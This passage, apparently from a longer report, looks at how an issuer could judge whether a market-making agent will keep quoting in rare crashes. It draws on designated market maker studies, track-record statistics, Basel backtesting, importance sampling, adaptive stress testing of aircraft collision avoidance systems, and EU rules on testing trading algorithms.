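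*Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Price Informativeness?* (2022) studied conditions closer to market stress. It used a similar volume threshold to examine company earnings announcements and found that designated market makers helped prices reflect the news, especially when uncertainty was high, capital was scarce or the market was falling. Part of the effect came through more trading by informed investors, such as those who sold borrowed shares on bad news. Informed trading makes prices more accurate, but it is also the source of adverse selection. A market maker graded against a reference strategy could therefore score worse in the periods when its presence helped the market most. Earnings announcements are scheduled, however, so a market maker can prepare for them in a way it can't for a sudden crash.

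### Which companies have a designated market maker?

In many other markets, a company or a trading firm chooses whether to sign a market-making contract. *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (2005) found that on the Paris stock exchange, younger, smaller and less volatile companies were more likely to want a designated dealer. As with the Swedish contracts, this self-selection can make comparisons misleading, since stocks with a dealer might fall less in a crash only because less volatile companies hired one.

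Trading firms with plenty of capital and good risk controls have less to fear from a duty to quote in a crash, so they should be more willing to accept one. Firms with duties could therefore perform better in crashes even if the duties had no effect.

An issuer that wants to hire a reliable firm can use willingness to accept a strict crash clause as a clue. It doesn't much matter to the issuer whether the clause made the firm reliable or revealed that it already was. The difference matters to a regulator that imposes the same clause on every firm, because the regulator gets no such clue and benefits only if the clause changes what firms do.

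Theissen and Westheide (2022), in *One for the Money, Two for the Show?*, found that stocks on Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic market, became more liquid when they gained designated market makers and less liquid when they lost them. The number of designated market makers also affects peer comparison. A US stock has only one (Bellia et al., 2024), so a principal there can't compare the firm with another that has the same duty in the same stock. The principal must instead compare it with voluntary traders in that stock, whose obligations differ, or with designated market makers in other stocks, whose conditions differ.

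### March 2020

That problem underlies a dispute between the two main US stock exchanges over the market turmoil of early 2020. Mackintosh (2020) writes in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* that the New York Stock Exchange's designated market makers are marketed as a way to absorb imbalances and reduce volatility, especially on volatile days. Mackintosh disputes this. He says that these market makers and the exchange's floor brokers see most of their dedicated orders around the auctions that open and close the trading day. He reasons that if the market makers reduced volatility, the exchange's stocks should be less volatile than other stocks at those times, above all in stressed markets.

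Mackintosh is the chief economist of Nasdaq, which competes with the New York Stock Exchange to list companies' shares. Nasdaq gains and its rival loses if companies stop believing that a designated market maker is worth having, so either exchange's comparison of the stocks deserves a close look.

Different companies list on the two exchanges, so a simple comparison of volatility would partly reflect differences between the companies. Suppose New York's stocks normally moved by 1.0% around the close and Nasdaq's by 1.2%, and that in the crisis they moved by 3.0% and 3.6%. New York's stocks would have been calmer in the crisis, but volatility would have tripled on both exchanges, so there would be no sign that the designated market makers helped more in stress than in calm. A fairer test would match companies by size, industry and earlier volatility, then compare how much each group's volatility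 changed. If the test covered only the auctions, it would still provide little evidence about the middle of the day.

A presence rule would have been a weak check on these firms. In a heavily traded stock, the 10% requirement amounts to 39 minutes of the trading day, and a market maker could have met it during the calmest 39 minutes. Because the requirement drops once average volume passes a threshold, panic selling can also loosen it. If a stock's average volume rises from 800,000 shares a day to 1.6 million, its market maker moves to the 10% requirement the following month, when the market may still be in trouble.

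Comparing market makers with a reference strategy would require data on their own trades, because a stock's volatility doesn't show whether its market maker bought well, badly or not at all. The most useful peer comparison would probably be among the designated firms. Bessembinder and colleagues counted seven during the period they studied, each responsible for between 56 and 1,185 stocks. Firms with portfolios that large could be compared on similar stocks, which would reveal more about the agents than comparing exchanges.

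### Vaults that also buy from failed traders

Crypto prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, and exchanges forcibly closed billions of dollars of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money. Market-making vaults, funds in which a program or manager makes markets with money pooled from the public, can profit from such a crash. Some vaults also take over positions, usually at a discount, from traders whose collateral has run out.

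The extra role makes a vault's profit hard to interpret. Suppose a vault loses $2 million on its ordinary quotes during a crash. It also takes over assets worth $50 million for $45 million and resells them at the market price, gaining $5 million, so its owners end up $3 million ahead. If the price had dropped another 20% before the vault could resell, it would have received only $40 million, and the owners would have lost $7 million in total. The profit compensates the owners for taking that risk and doesn't show whether the vault kept good quotes.

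A presence rule would grade only the vault's quotes, so the vault could fail it while making money. The vault would be $3 million ahead of a reference strategy of holding cash, but a reference for the quotes alone would show the $2 million loss. A rival that quoted equally well but had no access to the failed traders' positions would rank $5 million below the vault. The owners need separate accounts for quoting and for handling failed traders' positions before they can use any of these comparisons.

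A vault can also leave the market because its owners withdraw their money. Bessembinder and colleagues cite research on mutual funds, where investors who withdraw impose costs on those who remain, so everyone has a reason to withdraw early. After bad news, withdrawals were larger at funds whose assets were hard to sell. A vault that lets its owners withdraw at short notice could face the same problem in a crash, when its assets are hardest to sell. Its program might still be running but have no money left to quote with. A presence rule would record this absence as the agent's failure, even though the owners decided to leave.

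## How much can a track record prove about rare events?

An issuer that has studied past crashes still has to decide whether to trust its own agent in the next one, and the obvious evidence is how the agent behaved in earlier ones. Suppose the agent has been through five crashes without failing, where failing means that it stopped quoting before it had lost the $500,000 it agreed to bear. An agent that fails quite often could easily have the same record.

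### Five clean crashes

If the agent fails each crash with probability p, and one crash doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean crashes in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

An agent that fails in 20% of crashes has a 33% chance of getting through five without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

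p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five crashes, this gives 45%. The issuer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails in no more than 45% of crashes. When p is small, the formula simplifies. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 100 clean crashes, the limit is about 3%. The shortcut is a poor approximation for short records (it gives 60% for five crashes) but a good one from about 30 crashes onwards.

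The issuer can also start from the claim it wants to make and work out how many clean crashes it needs. If a crash comes once every two years, the wait is long:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean crashes needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 50% of crashes | 5 | 10 |
| Fails in fewer than 20% | 14 | 28 |
| Fails in fewer than 10% | 29 | 58 |
| Fails in fewer than 5% | 59 | 118 |
| Fails in fewer than 1% | 299 | 598 |

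If the agent fails once, the 5% claim requires 93 crashes instead of 59, which would take 186 years. A good agent could easily fail once, since an agent that fails in 1% of crashes has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to automated cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

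Less serious events are more frequent, so testing for them takes less driving. Showing that a self-driving car matches the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash. An issuer could use the same approach and count every 10% fall in price as a crash. It would soon have a longer record, but only of how the agent handles 10% falls. That record wouldn't show whether the agent has a switch that turns it off after a 20% fall.

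A test that allows no deaths would also reject many good cars. Cars 20% safer than human drivers would have about a 91% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that such cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer than humans. Cars only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. Human drivers may improve in the meantime. Their death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design.

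Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone and need other methods as well, such as simulation.

### What testing adds to earlier beliefs

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already found the same problem in software. The safety requirement they describe as probably the most quoted, for civil aircraft, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They treat testing as a way of updating an observer's beliefs. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

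t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

The issuer can apply the same approach to the five crashes. If it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next crash will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% with n = 5, and the chance that the next five will all be clean is 55%. These figures sound better than the 45% limit because they average over all possible failure rates, while the limit is close to the worst rate that fits the record.

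An observer who is confident before the test will still be confident afterward, but mostly for reasons other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. This person essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

A contributor to a mailing list on system safety argues that Kalra and Paddock's calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* would be more realistic if it measured how much driving adds to existing confidence in a car, since nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. Even then, the contributor writes, strong claims remain hard to prove.

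An issuer therefore needs other reasons to trust its agent, such as a simple design that an outsider can inspect. The issuer can also reduce how much it has to trust the agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant had to be safer than that, it needed separate safety mechanisms. An issuer could similarly cap the agent's losses with a program that the agent can't change, or hire a second market maker that uses different software.

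### Five wins out of five

A comparison can produce a result much sooner. Suppose that agents A and B quote in the same asset through the same five crashes. The issuer expects A to be better and has decided in advance how to pick a winner, for example by how much each agent buys before it reaches its loss limit. A wins all five times. If the two were equally good, A would win each crash with probability one half, so the chance of five wins would be

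(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

This calculation is a one-sided sign test. Since 0.031 is below the usual 5% cut-off, the issuer can conclude that A is better than B, meaning it would win more than half of all crashes. If the issuer hadn't picked A in advance, five wins for B would have counted equally, and the chance would double to 6.25%.

Five crashes can be enough to show that A is better than B, even though they reveal little about an agent's failure rate, because A only has to win more than 50% of the time to count as better. Five wins out of five show, with 95% confidence, that A wins at least 55% of the time. By the same arithmetic, five clean crashes show that an agent behaves well at least 55% of the time. To show that A beats B in more than 95% of crashes, the issuer would again need 59 wins in a row.

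Every crash also adds information to the comparison, because one agent does better than the other each time. Counting failures would yield less, because a decent agent seldom fails. Both agents also face the same crash, so its common effect on their results cancels out. Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers has neither benefit, because it counts only deaths and the cars and humans don't meet the same emergencies. That is partly why it needs about 40 times as many miles as the test with no deaths.

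As with any peer comparison, both agents may be bad. If A stops quoting after three minutes of every crash and B stops after two, A wins five times out of five, but neither is any use to the issuer. The result is more useful if the issuer already has good reason to trust B.

Five crashes will also often be too few. An agent that would beat its rival in 80% of crashes has only a 33% chance of winning all five. With 18 crashes, it would have an 87% chance of getting the 13 wins it would need, but 18 crashes would take 36 years.

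### Counting breaches at banks

Bank supervisors use a formal version of the test against a fixed limit, and they have far more data. A bank's risk model produces a daily estimate called value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basle (now Basel) Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count how often a bank's actual loss exceeded the estimate over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three of these breaches a year. Up to four puts the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, so the method is often called the traffic-light test.

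The committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone:

| Share of days on which losses stay within the estimate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Even with 250 observations a year and an event that should happen on one day in a hundred, a model that breaches twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones. The issuer has much less data to judge from, with only one observation every two years.

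The Basel Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the same boundaries but renames the middle zone amber. If a model falls in the red zone, the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rises by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0.

### Comparing one risk model with another

Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, argue that supervisors should add comparative backtests, which measure a bank's model against a standard one. The traffic-light test can't rank two models, and a pass doesn't prove that a model is correct. In a comparative test, each model instead receives a score every day, and the lower average is better. For a 99% value at risk, one suitable score is

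1% of the estimate + any loss beyond the estimate.

Suppose one model estimates $1 million every day and another estimates $2 million. On a calm day, the first scores $10,000 better. On a day when the bank loses $3 million, the first scores $2.01 million and the second $1.02 million, so the second is $990,000 better. The second model has the better overall score if such days come more often than one in a hundred; otherwise the first does. The score therefore favours the estimate closer to the right level, and it reflects the size of each loss as well as whether the loss breached the estimate.

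*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) compares the two kinds of test using 10,000 simulations of 250 trading days. The better model used information that changed every day, while the cruder one ignored it and used the long-run average. When the bank had the better model, the traditional traffic-light test put it in the green zone 89% of the time and a comparative test did so 88% of the time. When the bank had the cruder model and the better one was the standard, the traditional tests still tended to accept the bank's model. It was correct given the little information it used, and those tests could not show that a better model was available.

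An issuer can't simply copy these scores, because a bank's model forecasts losses while a market maker has to act. But the same problem can arise with market makers, since an agent can stay within every limit in its contract even though another agent would have served the issuer much better.

### Who has to prove what?

A statistical test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. When data are scarce, the test usually fails to reject the null hypothesis, so the result usually favors whoever benefits from that assumption.

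The issuer's starting assumption can matter more than anything the agent did. If the issuer assumes that the agent fails in at most 5% of crashes, one failure in five crashes isn't enough to reject that assumption, because it would happen fairly often by chance. The issuer therefore keeps the agent unless it fails at least twice. Even an agent that fails in 20% of crashes would have a 74% chance of being kept. If the issuer instead assumes that the agent fails in at least 5% of crashes, even a perfect record over five crashes isn't enough to reject that assumption, so the issuer would accept no agent.

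Fissler and colleagues describe the same choice in banking. If the null hypothesis is that the bank's model is at least as good as the standard one, the supervisor has to show that it's worse. Changing the null hypothesis to "at most as good" shifts the burden to the bank, which then has to show that its model is better. They compare this second arrangement to drug regulation, where a company needs comparative clinical trials before it can sell a medicine.

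Running both tests puts the bank's model in the green zone if it is demonstrably better than the standard, the red zone if it is demonstrably worse, and the yellow zone if neither is clear. For the issuer with two agents and five crashes, 5–0 is green and 0–5 is red. Even 4–1 is yellow, because if the agents were equally good, A would still do at least that well 19% of the time.

Under the Basel Committee's approach, a bank whose model is in the yellow zone should generally face a higher capital requirement unless the bank can show that the model is sound, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove that a problem exists.

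The right choice depends on which mistake would be worse. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the developer has to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers. If cars that aren't safer pass by luck, people may die, but if safer cars fail by bad luck, people keep dying in accidents those cars would have prevented. Kalra and Paddock mention a compromise called a non-inferiority test, in which the developer only has to show that its cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers.

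An issuer that can lose at most $500,000 and can easily replace its agent might reasonably trust the agent until it fails, but an issuer that hands over all its capital should want proof first. That proof could take a century, so the practical options are to hand over less capital or to rely on evidence other than the agent's record.

### When the arithmetic breaks down

These calculations assume that the next crash will be drawn at random from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on the same mailing list, points out that the mileage figures hold only if automated cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. Crashes vary at least as much as driving conditions do. The Flash Crash lasted less than an hour, and the turmoil of early 2020 lasted weeks.

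Suppose the agent handles ordinary crashes perfectly but always fails when the main exchange halts trading, which happens in 20% of crashes. It has a 33% chance of getting through five crashes without failing. If halts later occur in 60% of crashes, the agent will fail in 60% of them, which is above the formula's 45% limit. That limit was correct for the old mix of crashes but doesn't apply to the new one.

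Crashes may also be connected. The Basel Committee warns that a sudden change in how markets behave can produce many breaches in a short time, all for the same reason. The issuer may learn little more from five crashes in one week than from a single crash, and after a single crash with no failure, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is still 95%.

For the same reason, an issuer can't make up for a short record by running many copies of the agent. A hundred cars collect evidence a hundred times as fast as one because each meets different traffic, but a hundred copies of a market maker all go through the same crash. Using different programs helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for all of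 them.

The agent also changes. If its developer replaces the underlying model once a year and a market crash comes every two years, most versions will never face a crash, and a record of five crashes without a failure will span five versions. An update made to fix a problem can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini write that the only apparent way to be confident that an update hasn't done this is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. By that standard, the count of crashes handled without a failure restarts at zero after every update.

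The issuer could instead treat the five crashes as evidence about the developer. Littlewood and Strigini apply the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula this way, to methods of developing software. A method that has worked five times out of five has an 86% chance of working again, if the observer starts with no opinion and the new product is similar to the old ones. But they note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. An issuer would have the same trouble judging whether this year's agent is similar enough to the one that survived the last crash.

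## What can simulated emergencies add?

An issuer can simulate 299 crashes in an afternoon instead of waiting 598 years for them to happen. It can also rerun the same crash with a different agent, or with the same agent after an update. But a simulated record without failures only shows how the agent behaves in the simulator, and even there the rarest failures take a lot of computing to find.

### Ten million runs

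Suppose an agent fails, by stopping its quotes too early, on one simulated day in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know this rate can run n random days and divide the number of failures by n, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If the true chance of failure is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p) ÷ (n × p)),

which is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, and 100 failures take about ten million runs. At one second per run, the tester would wait 116 days for the answer and start again after the next update. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the example of a near collision with a chance of one in a billion, which takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate reliably.

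### Making rare conditions common

Nearly all of those runs simulate quiet days, when the agent is unlikely to fail. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in reality, then corrects the result for the difference.

Suppose the agent fails only when two things happen on the same day. The price falls very fast, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the agent's data feed runs late, which has a chance of 1 in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide on one day in 100,000. The tester changes the simulator so that each of them happens on half of all days, and gives every run a weight:

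weight = real probability of the run's conditions ÷ their probability in the test.

| Very fast price fall | Late data feed | Real probability | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |
| Yes | No | 0.00099 | 0.25 | 0.00396 |
| No | Yes | 0.00999 | 0.25 | 0.03996 |
| No | No | 0.98901 | 0.25 | 3.95604 |

The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs. In 300 runs, the tester should see about 75 failures, so the estimate is

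75 × 0.00004 ÷ 300 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. The typical error is again 10%, after 300 runs instead of ten million.

300 runs are enough only because the tester knew what makes the agent fail. Suppose the agent also fails when two exchanges halt at once, a 1 in 50,000 event that the tester left at its natural frequency. The true risk is then three times as high. But 300 runs have only a 0.6% chance of including such a day, so the tester will almost certainly report 1 in 100,000 again, with the same apparent precision. If a double halt occurs on an otherwise quiet day, that run gets a weight of almost 4 and pushes the estimate above 1%. The method is still right on average, because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

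Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the test probabilities can be difficult. The cross-entropy method can help by adjusting them over several rounds. The tester runs a batch, finds which conditions led to the worst results, and makes those conditions more common in the next batch. This won't help with a double halt if no batch contains one.

The weights also depend on real-world probabilities that someone has to supply. Exchanges can become overloaded in a crash, so data feeds probably run late more often during one. If the feed runs late on half of the days with a very fast price fall, the true risk is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Aircraft modellers face the same problem. Aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce the wrong mix of encounters.

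### Searching for a likely disaster

A tester who doesn't know what makes an agent fail can let a program look for it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, built such a search for aircraft. Their program plays the agent's opponent. At each step of a simulated encounter, it chooses what the environment does next, and a learning algorithm improves its choices by means of a score:

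- a large reward if the encounter ends in failure
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to how far the encounter was from failure
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what the opponent chose.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest score. Three mildly unlucky steps with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. Two ordinary steps at 0.9 and one very unlikely step at 0.0001 have a combined probability of only 0.000081, so the opponent chooses the first path. Without the logarithms, the opponent could make one aircraft swerve into the other at the last second, and the designers would learn very little from that.

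The opponent doesn't need to see inside the agent. Lee and colleagues had the collision avoidance software only as a finished program and couldn't read its internal state, so they controlled just the random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates chance events. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising point and vary what happens next. A market-making firm could allow this kind of test without showing anyone its code.

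Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever there was a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a path to a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison, plain Monte Carlo simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search.

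In some of these failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other. Others happened only when a pilot flew hard against the advice before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. Making ACAS X handle sudden manoeuvres would mean alerting pilots more often, so its designers had to decide which failures were likely enough to fix.

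The search also covered encounters among three aircraft and found near collisions in 25 of 100. In some, every aircraft received the same instruction and none gained vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. For a market maker, the equivalent search would let the opponent choose when sellers arrive, which exchange halts and when the data feed runs late. It could measure how close the agent came to failing by the smallest amount the agent was still offering to buy.

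A variant called differential adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. In one search of 27,000 paths, it found 28 on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. In another search of 27,000, it found 39 on which TCAS failed but ACAS X didn't. An issuer could run this search after every update to look for simulated crashes that the old version of its agent survives and the new one doesn't. This could reveal that an update has made the agent worse before a real crash does, though the old version's track record still wouldn't carry over to the new one.

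### From a failure to its probability

The 18% in that experiment is the share of encounters in which an opponent that controlled the pilots' manoeuvres could cause a near collision, not the chance of one occurring. When other researchers ran a later prototype through almost six million randomly generated encounters, near collisions occurred in about 0.017% of them, roughly a thousandth as often.

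Knowing the most likely path to failure doesn't tell us the total probability of failure either. Suppose one path has a chance of 1 in a million, and a thousand variations of a different failure have a chance of 1 in 10 million each. The search reports only the single path, but the thousand others together have a chance of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as high. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of searches for failures, which tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest unexplored. Lee and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether no failure was reachable or the program missed one.

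*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and says that the probability matters for certification. The first task can still help with the second. For example, a search might find that the agent fails when two exchanges halt, and the tester could then use importance sampling to simulate such double halts more often.

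### Compared with having no system

Even a good estimate of the failure probability doesn't tell a regulator whether it is low enough. Aviation answers this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system ÷ chance without it.

Both chances come from the same simulated encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, the encounter models behind the ACAS X work were based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of such a model generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another generates their movement from moment to moment.

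By this method, TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 12.5%) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (about 1.6%) when both do and their pilots follow its advice. Earlier, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters and got a ratio of 1.59% for the current version with both aircraft responding. The international standard, Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, allows risk ratios of up to 18% when the other aircraft has no such system and 4% when both have one and respond.

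For other aircraft, regulators can calculate the required ratio from the level of safety they want. NASA describes this for drones, which need to detect and avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board. If an airspace would have 50 near collisions per million flight hours without the system and the regulator will accept 5, the ratio can be at most 10%. If traffic grows and the 50 becomes 100, a system with a 10% ratio no longer meets the goal.

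ASTM International, a standards body, plans to refine these ratios in a revision of its current *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), which covers smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft. The revision would take into account newer research, including ASSURE's *Risk Ratio Validation* (2024).

ACAS X shows how much a result depends on the choice of encounters. Lee and colleagues report the chance of a near collision in three simulated sets:

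| Number of encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

ACAS X is safer in all three sets, which is good evidence that it is an improvement, but a buyer who saw only the last row would expect too much of it. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS in March 2022, and its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) put the reduction at about 20%.

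A low risk ratio can also hide accidents that the system causes. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in near collisions without the system. With it, 70 of those still do, and its advice causes another 30 in encounters that would otherwise have passed safely. The risk ratio is 10%, but the system causes 30% of the near collisions that remain. In one TCAS encounter that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft crossed in altitude three times because the advice kept arriving too late to match their positions.

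Aviation therefore measures the number of alerts as well as the ratio. ACAS X roughly halved the number of alerts in one set of encounters, which matters because pilots who hear too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them. An issuer should similarly count how often an agent leaves the market for no good reason, because an agent that stops quoting at every small price fall will lose very little in crashes.

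### Checking the simulator in the air

A simulator's assumptions about people can matter as much as its physics. Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always obey the collision avoidance system after a fixed delay. But in 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which conflicted with those from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system.

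Developers therefore fly real aircraft too. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in its main development tests. These were far too few to measure a rare risk, but the team used them to correct the simulator and find problems. Airline pilots then tried the system for nine months across the United States, which led to further changes. A guide for drones from ASTM International, last updated in January 2026, likewise has developers validate their models with flight tests before using them to compute the risk ratio.

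A ratio from one setting doesn't carry over to another. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) tested three sensors and concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. By the same reasoning, a market maker's simulated results in a heavily traded token are weak evidence of how it would do in one that a few hundred people trade.

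### Compared with a careful human

It is easy to do better than having no system. Rules for automated cars instead compare the car with a competent and careful human driver. That standard is stricter than the average driver used in the mileage calculations, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Under UN Regulation 157, a car that keeps its own lane on motorways must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance defines "preventable" partly through a model driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 times the force of gravity. Suppose another car cuts in travelling 20 km/h slower. The model driver gets about 10 metres closer before slowing to the same speed. The automated car must therefore avoid a car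 that cuts in 15 metres ahead, because the model driver would, but a collision with one that cuts in 5 metres ahead doesn't count as preventable, because the model driver would hit it too.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it gives no numbers for things like how quickly such a driver brakes.

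Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a more demanding reference called NIEON, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's researchers calculated that this driver would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and that Waymo's system would have prevented 75%. This is a strong result, though Waymo developed both the system and the reference.

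A model driver is only useful as a standard if it resembles a real one. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) found that many of the models researchers use to simulate people's reactions to automated cars had never been checked against natural driving, including the intelligent driver model, one of the two most common. The paper concerns research on how cars interact with people, not the UN rule, but it recommends comparing a model with recorded traffic before using it to test a car, and any reference driver should have to pass that check.

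An issuer could define a careful and competent market maker in the same way. The model might take ten seconds to recognise a crash, widen its spread from 0.5% to 2%, and keep bidding for $100,000 at a time until it has lost $500,000. The tester would run the model and the agent through the same simulated crashes and count those in which the agent stopped quoting and the model didn't. If the exchange breaks down, neither can quote, so the agent isn't blamed, as it could be under a fixed floor.

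The numbers are hard to choose. The Flash Crash records could supply realistic reaction times and positions, but whether a careful market maker stops after losing $50,000 or $500,000 depends on what the principal is paying for.

### What EU rules require of trading algorithms

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU already have to run stress tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, a firm must establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys it or substantially updates it. Article 10 of the regulation adds a yearly test of whether its systems and controls can withstand increased order flow or market stress. The firm designs the tests to suit its own trading and must keep them away from its live systems. The same article names two tests that every firm must include:

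- twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months
- twice the highest trading volume the firm reached in the previous six months.

If a firm's busiest load in the past six months was 10,000 messages a second, it has to test 20,000. These tests can reveal a program that freezes under load, which is a danger in a crash, but they mostly measure capacity. An agent that processes all 20,000 messages and responds by cancelling every quote has still handled the load. Six quiet months also make the next test easier, because the firm doubles a smaller number. A rule in Better Regulation's database makes trading venues start instead from the busiest load of the previous five years and also simulate failures and outages.

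The duty to test for "market stresses" is broader than the two tests specifically required, so a firm could include a 40% fall in price, and a careful firm probably would. But neither required test specifies a price fall or gives a principal a figure for comparing agents.

### Replaying a past crash

The obvious emergency to simulate is one that has already happened. In a replay, the tester feeds the agent recorded orders and prices from a past crash and calculates what the agent's trades would have earned. The main weakness of this method is that the simulated market barely responds to the strategy under test (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019, *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*).

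The earlier example with six market makers, in which the price fell to $0.60 if all of them left but only to $0.64 if one stayed, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the tester has a record of the crash in which everyone left, and uses it to judge whether an agent should have stayed:

| | Agent leaves | Agent stays | Cost of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded prices | $8.0 million | $7.5 million | $500,000 |
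| Market that reacts to the agent | $8.0 million | $7.8 million | $200,000 |

The replay makes staying in the market look two and a half times as expensive as it would have been, because the recorded price falls to $0.60 no matter how much the agent buys. It also leaves out the benefit to other holders of the token.

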